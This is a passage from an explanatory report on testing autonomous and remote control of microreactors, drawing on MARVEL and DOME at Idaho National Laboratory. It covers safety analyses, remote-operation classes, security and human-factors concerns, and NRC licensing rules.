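MARVEL would be a harder test because a controller would have to deal with several linked effects at once, and they happen at different speeds. Idaho National Laboratory describes the 85-kilowatt reactor as about 15 feet tall and 4 feet wide, cooled by a liquid mixture of sodium and potassium. The coolant circulates by convection, so its flow depends on the heat that the core produces. Turning a control drum changes the power, which changes the temperature and the flow, and the temperature in turn changes the reactivity.

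Engineers could test a drum movement on MACS, which simulates these effects, then repeat it on MARVEL and compare the results. If the results matched closely, they would support the many control studies that rely on simulated reactors. Otherwise, the differences would show which part of the simulated physics to correct before giving software more authority.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, INL engineers planned to assemble and test the drums and rod in Idaho Falls before sending them to the Transient Reactor Test facility, elsewhere on INL's site. MARVEL received its safety approval and coolant system in September 2026, and reports put the delivery of its fuel in November. INL has given conflicting dates for first criticality, December 2026 and 2027. After that, engineers would have to raise the power and learn how MARVEL behaves under ordinary control before they could run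 useful control experiments.

GE Vernova, which designs reactors and makes power-plant equipment, has proposed an experiment in remote and autonomous operation on MARVEL. The experiment will go well beyond the Purdue test if the software is allowed to turn the main drums to follow changing demand for power. If the software only makes small corrections to hold power steady, the reactor will be hotter and more realistic than Purdue's, but the control task will be no harder.

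### What DOME can add

MARVEL is the government's own reactor, while the Demonstration of Microreactor Experiments (DOME) is a test bed for private developers. INL made DOME by converting the containment building of an older reactor, Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, to hold fuelled reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. A developer can bring a reactor there without first building a containment structure or getting a commercial licence from the NRC. Radiant, a US company, planned to use DOME for Kaleidos, a helium-cooled microreactor designed to produce about 1 megawatt of electricity.

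Unlike PUR-1 and MARVEL, DOME could supply operating data from reactors that companies intend to sell. Those data became more useful in October 2026, when the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use analyses and test data from demonstrations under the Departments of Energy and War, as Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*. However, if operators make every adjustment during a successful run at DOME, the developer will learn about the fuel, the cooling and the shutdown equipment but will have no evidence that software can run the reactor without operators.

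## Can operators safely be reduced in number or moved off site?

The case for removing operators depends more on the reactor than on its software. If a reactor can settle into a safe state and cool down without human help, a bad command should cause a loss of electricity before it endangers anyone. INL has published enough of MARVEL's safety analysis to check this argument against a real design.

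### What MARVEL could survive without help

*MARVEL Documented Safety Analysis (DSA) Development Strategy and Results* (Gerstner, 2025) describes a simulated accident in which one of MARVEL's four control drums turns as far as its mechanical stop while the reactor is at full power, adding 40 cents of reactivity. Gerstner assumes that the protection system fails and that the engines that normally draw heat from the reactor have stopped. The fuel heats up, which lowers the reactivity, so the power levels off. Heat then spreads through the reactor's structure to the surrounding air. The fuel stays within its temperature limits, and no radioactive material escapes.

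*MARVEL Documented Safety Analysis (DSA)* (Patterson, 2024) gives temperatures for two other accidents, a loss of coolant flow and a loss of coolant. In both, the hottest fuel reaches 718°C, well below its limit of 900°C. The fuel's surface reaches 692°C, much closer to its limit of 764°C. All these figures come from computer models, because MARVEL has not yet run at power.

INL's engineers used their judgement to sort events into broad categories by frequency. They did not carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, the usual way to estimate how often combinations of failures will occur, because microreactors have too little reliability data (Patterson, 2023, *MARVEL Hazard Evaluation ECAR-6440*). They expect a single drum to move by mistake between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years. They judged the misplacement of all four drums to be rarer than once in a million years.

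A program that controls all four drums could make that second estimate too low. MARVEL has relays that prevent equipment faults and operator errors from withdrawing several drums at once. But a faulty program, or an intruder, could send each drum a command that looks normal. INL would need to show that the relays stop this too, and that the program cannot override them.

MARVEL's small size also makes it easier to cool. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of the reactor's earlier power. For MARVEL that is about 5 kilowatts, but for a 20-megawatt reactor at DOME it would be about 1.2 megawatts. Developers of larger microreactors therefore cannot rely on MARVEL's results to show that their designs will cool themselves.

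### What MARVEL's operators still do

In these accidents the reactor stabilizes but does not shut down. According to the 2023 evaluation, an operator must then press the scram button, which releases the drums so that springs turn their absorbers towards the core. The operator would probably have time to do this, because the reactor would already be stable.

The 2023 evaluation rated the scram button as safety-related, meaning it must work in an accident to prevent harm. Gerstner lists the scram as non-safety-related and assumes it is unavailable. Neither analysis relies on an operator to prevent fuel damage in these accidents, though a person or an automatic system would still have to finish the shutdown.

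Operators also restart the engines slowly after a shutdown, because cooling the reactor too fast would strain its metal, and they may decide to stop the reactor if a fire breaks out in the building. The protection system cannot do the restart for them. It can only release the drums, which have already turned by then. But it is a strong defence against bad control commands, because any one drum can shut the reactor down from full power, even if the other three stay at the positions that add the most reactivity.

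INL will clear the reactor building before MARVEL runs, and the operators will work from a control room 770 metres away. In the worst release that Patterson considers, a worker there would receive 27.5 rem, more than five times the annual limit for US radiation workers. The operators will already depend on instruments rather than sight and sound, so moving them further away would mainly change the communication link and the security it needs.

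### Five classes of remote operation

In *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors*, Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues (2025) sort remote operation into five classes by what a distant centre can control. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | What the remote centre can do | Security at the remote centre | Prospects under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
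| 1 | Receive data only | Ordinary company security, usually with a one-way data link | Already in use |
| 2 | Send commands from a fixed list, such as "go to 90% power" | Light if the main control room stays at the reactor; a guarded control room if it moves | Possibly practical |
| 3 | Directly control equipment with no safety role, such as a water pump | As for Class 2, plus protection for the computers and the communication path | Possibly practical |
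| 4 | Control equipment that affects safety indirectly, such as drum motors in some designs | Stricter computer security, and physical protection like a reactor's if sabotage could cause a release | Probably infeasible |
| 5 | Control safety-related equipment, such as the protection system | Close to that of a reactor site | Probably infeasible |

Ulrich and colleagues recommend an arrangement that fits Class 2. A distant operator sends only a power level, and software at the reactor checks that the change is safe in the reactor's current condition before acting. If the operator turned the drums directly, the same change in power could fall into Class 4. A developer may therefore be able to avoid some security requirements by keeping the software that moves the drums at the reactor.

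The location of autonomous software matters for the same reason. A program that runs entirely at the reactor adds no outside connection, but Oncken and colleagues consider it remote operation if the program depends on distant computers.

A reactor site would still need guards if its operators worked elsewhere. Oncken and colleagues assume that the site would follow the security rules for today's power plants, which require at least ten armed responders at all times. At the hypothetical $150,000 salary used earlier for a control-room post, ten guard posts would cost $7.5 million a year. That would add about $860 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a 1-megawatt reactor, ten times as much as the control-room post. Unless regulators accept fewer guards at microreactors, remote operation will save only a small part of the staffing cost.

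The communication link also creates risks. *Risk Analysis for Remote Operation of Microreactors* (Culler, Oncken and colleagues, 2024) considers network outages, lost messages, hacking and dishonest insiders. One example is a replay attack, in which an intruder records a genuine command and sends it again later. A fixed list of permitted commands would not catch this, because the replayed command is on the list. If the command were "go to 100% power", safety would depend on the reactor's own check of whether it could make that change. The pair of digital twins that INL planned for SPHERE would add another check, but if both used the same faulty model, they could both approve a bad command.

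### What MARVEL's network allows

In April 2026, Oncken and Eggers applied the five classes to MARVEL in *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor*. INL did not design the reactor for remote operation. Its controls share a largely undivided network with no outside connection, and MARVEL sits inside another reactor's facility, the Transient Reactor Test facility, which remote operation could also affect. Oncken and Eggers think INL is unlikely to let any outside computer, even one on the laboratory's own network, connect digitally to MARVEL's controls, a restriction that would rule out Class 3.

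Class 2 may still be possible over an analog link, in which a voltage or switch position represents each permitted command. Such a link could carry "go to 80% power" but not a computer program, so an intruder could misuse the permitted commands but could not install new software through it. The remote centre would have to stay within INL's network boundary, perhaps in Idaho Falls. Oncken and Eggers add that Class 3 might have been possible if INL had planned for remote operation from the start.

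These limits restrict what engineers can test on MARVEL. Power Magazine says the reactor will help researchers explore technologies including remote monitoring and autonomous control. One-way monitoring should be easier to test than autonomous control. Engineers probably could not repeat the PUR-1 experiment, because it needed a digital connection. Instead, they would have to run the control software inside MARVEL's isolated network or reduce its output to a few analog commands.

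GE Vernova's plan for MARVEL is also hard to fit within these limits. Beck and Lu (2026) presented it in *MARVEL* in March, before INL's study came out. They propose trying a remote scram on MACS, then sending a one-way analog signal during MARVEL's first criticality tests, and then demonstrating two-way wireless control at full power in 2028. They name Starlink and Verizon as possible carriers. The analog step resembles what Oncken and Eggers consider possible, but a commercial wireless link would extend beyond INL's boundary, so either the plan or the restrictions would have to change.

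A remote scram is also hard to place in the five classes. It seems to belong in Class 5, the most restricted, because it acts on the protection system, but a command that can only shut a reactor down is much less dangerous than one that can raise its power. An intruder could use it to cut off a village's electricity, which would be serious in an arctic winter, but not to overheat the core by adding reactivity.

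GE Vernova's main interest is a backup control room for the BWRX-300, a much larger reactor. Beck and Lu argue that a control room inside the plant exposes its backup staff to the accident they are trying to manage, and that each reactor needs its own backup room. A shared remote room could be safer and cheaper. It would move operators off site and reduce their number, but people would still give the commands.

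### Operators who seldom operate

The operators who remain will have less to do, but their work may be harder. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human-factors psychologists at the NRC, warn in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* that people can lose track of a plant's condition when they rarely intervene. A long quiet period can end with an alarm that requires a diagnosis and several quick decisions, and by then the operator may be out of practice at the manual steps. Operators who trust the software too much may also miss its mistakes, and those who trust it too little may interrupt it needlessly.

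Someone who watches several reactors can also act on the wrong one, and problems can overlap. If each reactor needed an hour of attention at random times, on average once every 30 days, an operator with five reactors would face a new problem while busy with another about once every three years. With 100 reactors, this would happen about 13 times a month. A storm, a network failure or a faulty software update would be worse, because it could affect many reactors at once.

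A large centre could afford more operators. In the earlier cost example, a second operator for 100 reactors would keep the total cost below $2 a megawatt-hour. Most of the saving comes from sharing a crew among reactors, so developers gain little by cutting the number of operators to the minimum.

Extra remote operators cannot help if the connection to the reactor fails. According to NRC findings summarized by Culler and colleagues, a local crew, on site or nearby, is unavoidable for emergencies. A mine might train some of its existing workers for this, but a small village might have to pay people to be on call, which would reduce the savings from moving the control room.

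Lauren Fortier, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who supervised reactors in the US Navy, has worked with INL on how software should share control with people. Fortier collaborated with its Human System Simulation Laboratory partly to learn what operators need to see when they take over from a failed machine. As Apte reports, Fortier would begin by automating the steps operators already follow, so that they can recognize what the software is doing. Later versions of the software would work out their own steps towards a goal.

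Fortier uses finite state automata, which are sets of rules that link the plant's possible conditions to the events that change them. One rule might be to hold power steady if a pump stops while power is rising. Engineers can read every rule before the software runs. Fortier avoids machine learning because engineers do not yet have the tools to validate it for this work. Al Rashdan and colleagues are less cautious in INL's framework, where they expect machine learning to choose the power targets.

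Neither Apte nor Morrow and Hughes Green report results from trials with operators. The NRC has a suitable tool for such trials in Rancor Microworld, a simplified simulator from INL that can show several reactors on one display. But no published trial appears to have tested how well people supervise an autonomous microreactor or take over from its software, so estimates of how many reactors one person can watch are still assumptions.

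### What the licensing rules allow

The NRC's Part 53, a licensing rule for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that it distinguishes plants that need operators to act to deal with an accident from "self-reliant" plants, which do not. This distinction affects how closely the NRC reviews the operators' tasks and equipment. Part 53 also requires good human-factors design "in all locations where human activities are expected" for safety or emergency response, which would include a remote centre with such duties.

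A self-reliant plant might still have operators. Oncken and colleagues studied the proposed version of Part 53 in 2025 and concluded that such a plant could use operators with a new general licence, who have fewer responsibilities than today's licensed operators. They also concluded that the plant could put its main control room at a remote centre, though the room would still need bullet-resistant construction, controlled access and security staff. The proposal had no specific rules for remote operation.

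According to the 2023 evaluation, MARVEL could avoid damage without an operator but would need one to finish the shutdown. MARVEL does not need an NRC licence, but for a commercial reactor with the same limitation, the NRC would face a difficult decision about whether it was self-reliant. The developer could also add an automatic way to complete the shutdown, and then prove that it worked.

Another rule, Part 57, is meant for microreactors and other designs whose accidents would have limited consequences. It was still under development in July 2026. By then, NRC researchers had published work on what "autonomy" means for a reactor and were developing guidance for the staff who will review such designs. Until the rule and the guidance are final, a developer cannot be sure what evidence the NRC will want for a reactor with nobody on site.

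Developers want an answer soon, and some consider remote operation essential to their business, according to Oncken and colleagues. Morrow and Hughes Green do not oppose smaller crews, but they want developers to show in realistic tests that the remaining operators can handle both normal operation and emergencies. Culler and colleagues warn that even a slightly faulty introduction could turn the public against remote operation and stop progress indefinitely, which gives developers a commercial reason to be patient as well.

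Under the rule on demonstration data that the NRC finalized in October 2026, a developer could provide some of this evidence using measurements from a DOE-authorized reactor. Measurements showing that rising fuel temperature steadied the power as predicted, for example, could help a similar commercial reactor qualify as self-reliant. To justify a smaller crew, the developer would also need records of what the operators did during the demonstration, how often they had to correct the software, and how quickly they noticed problems.
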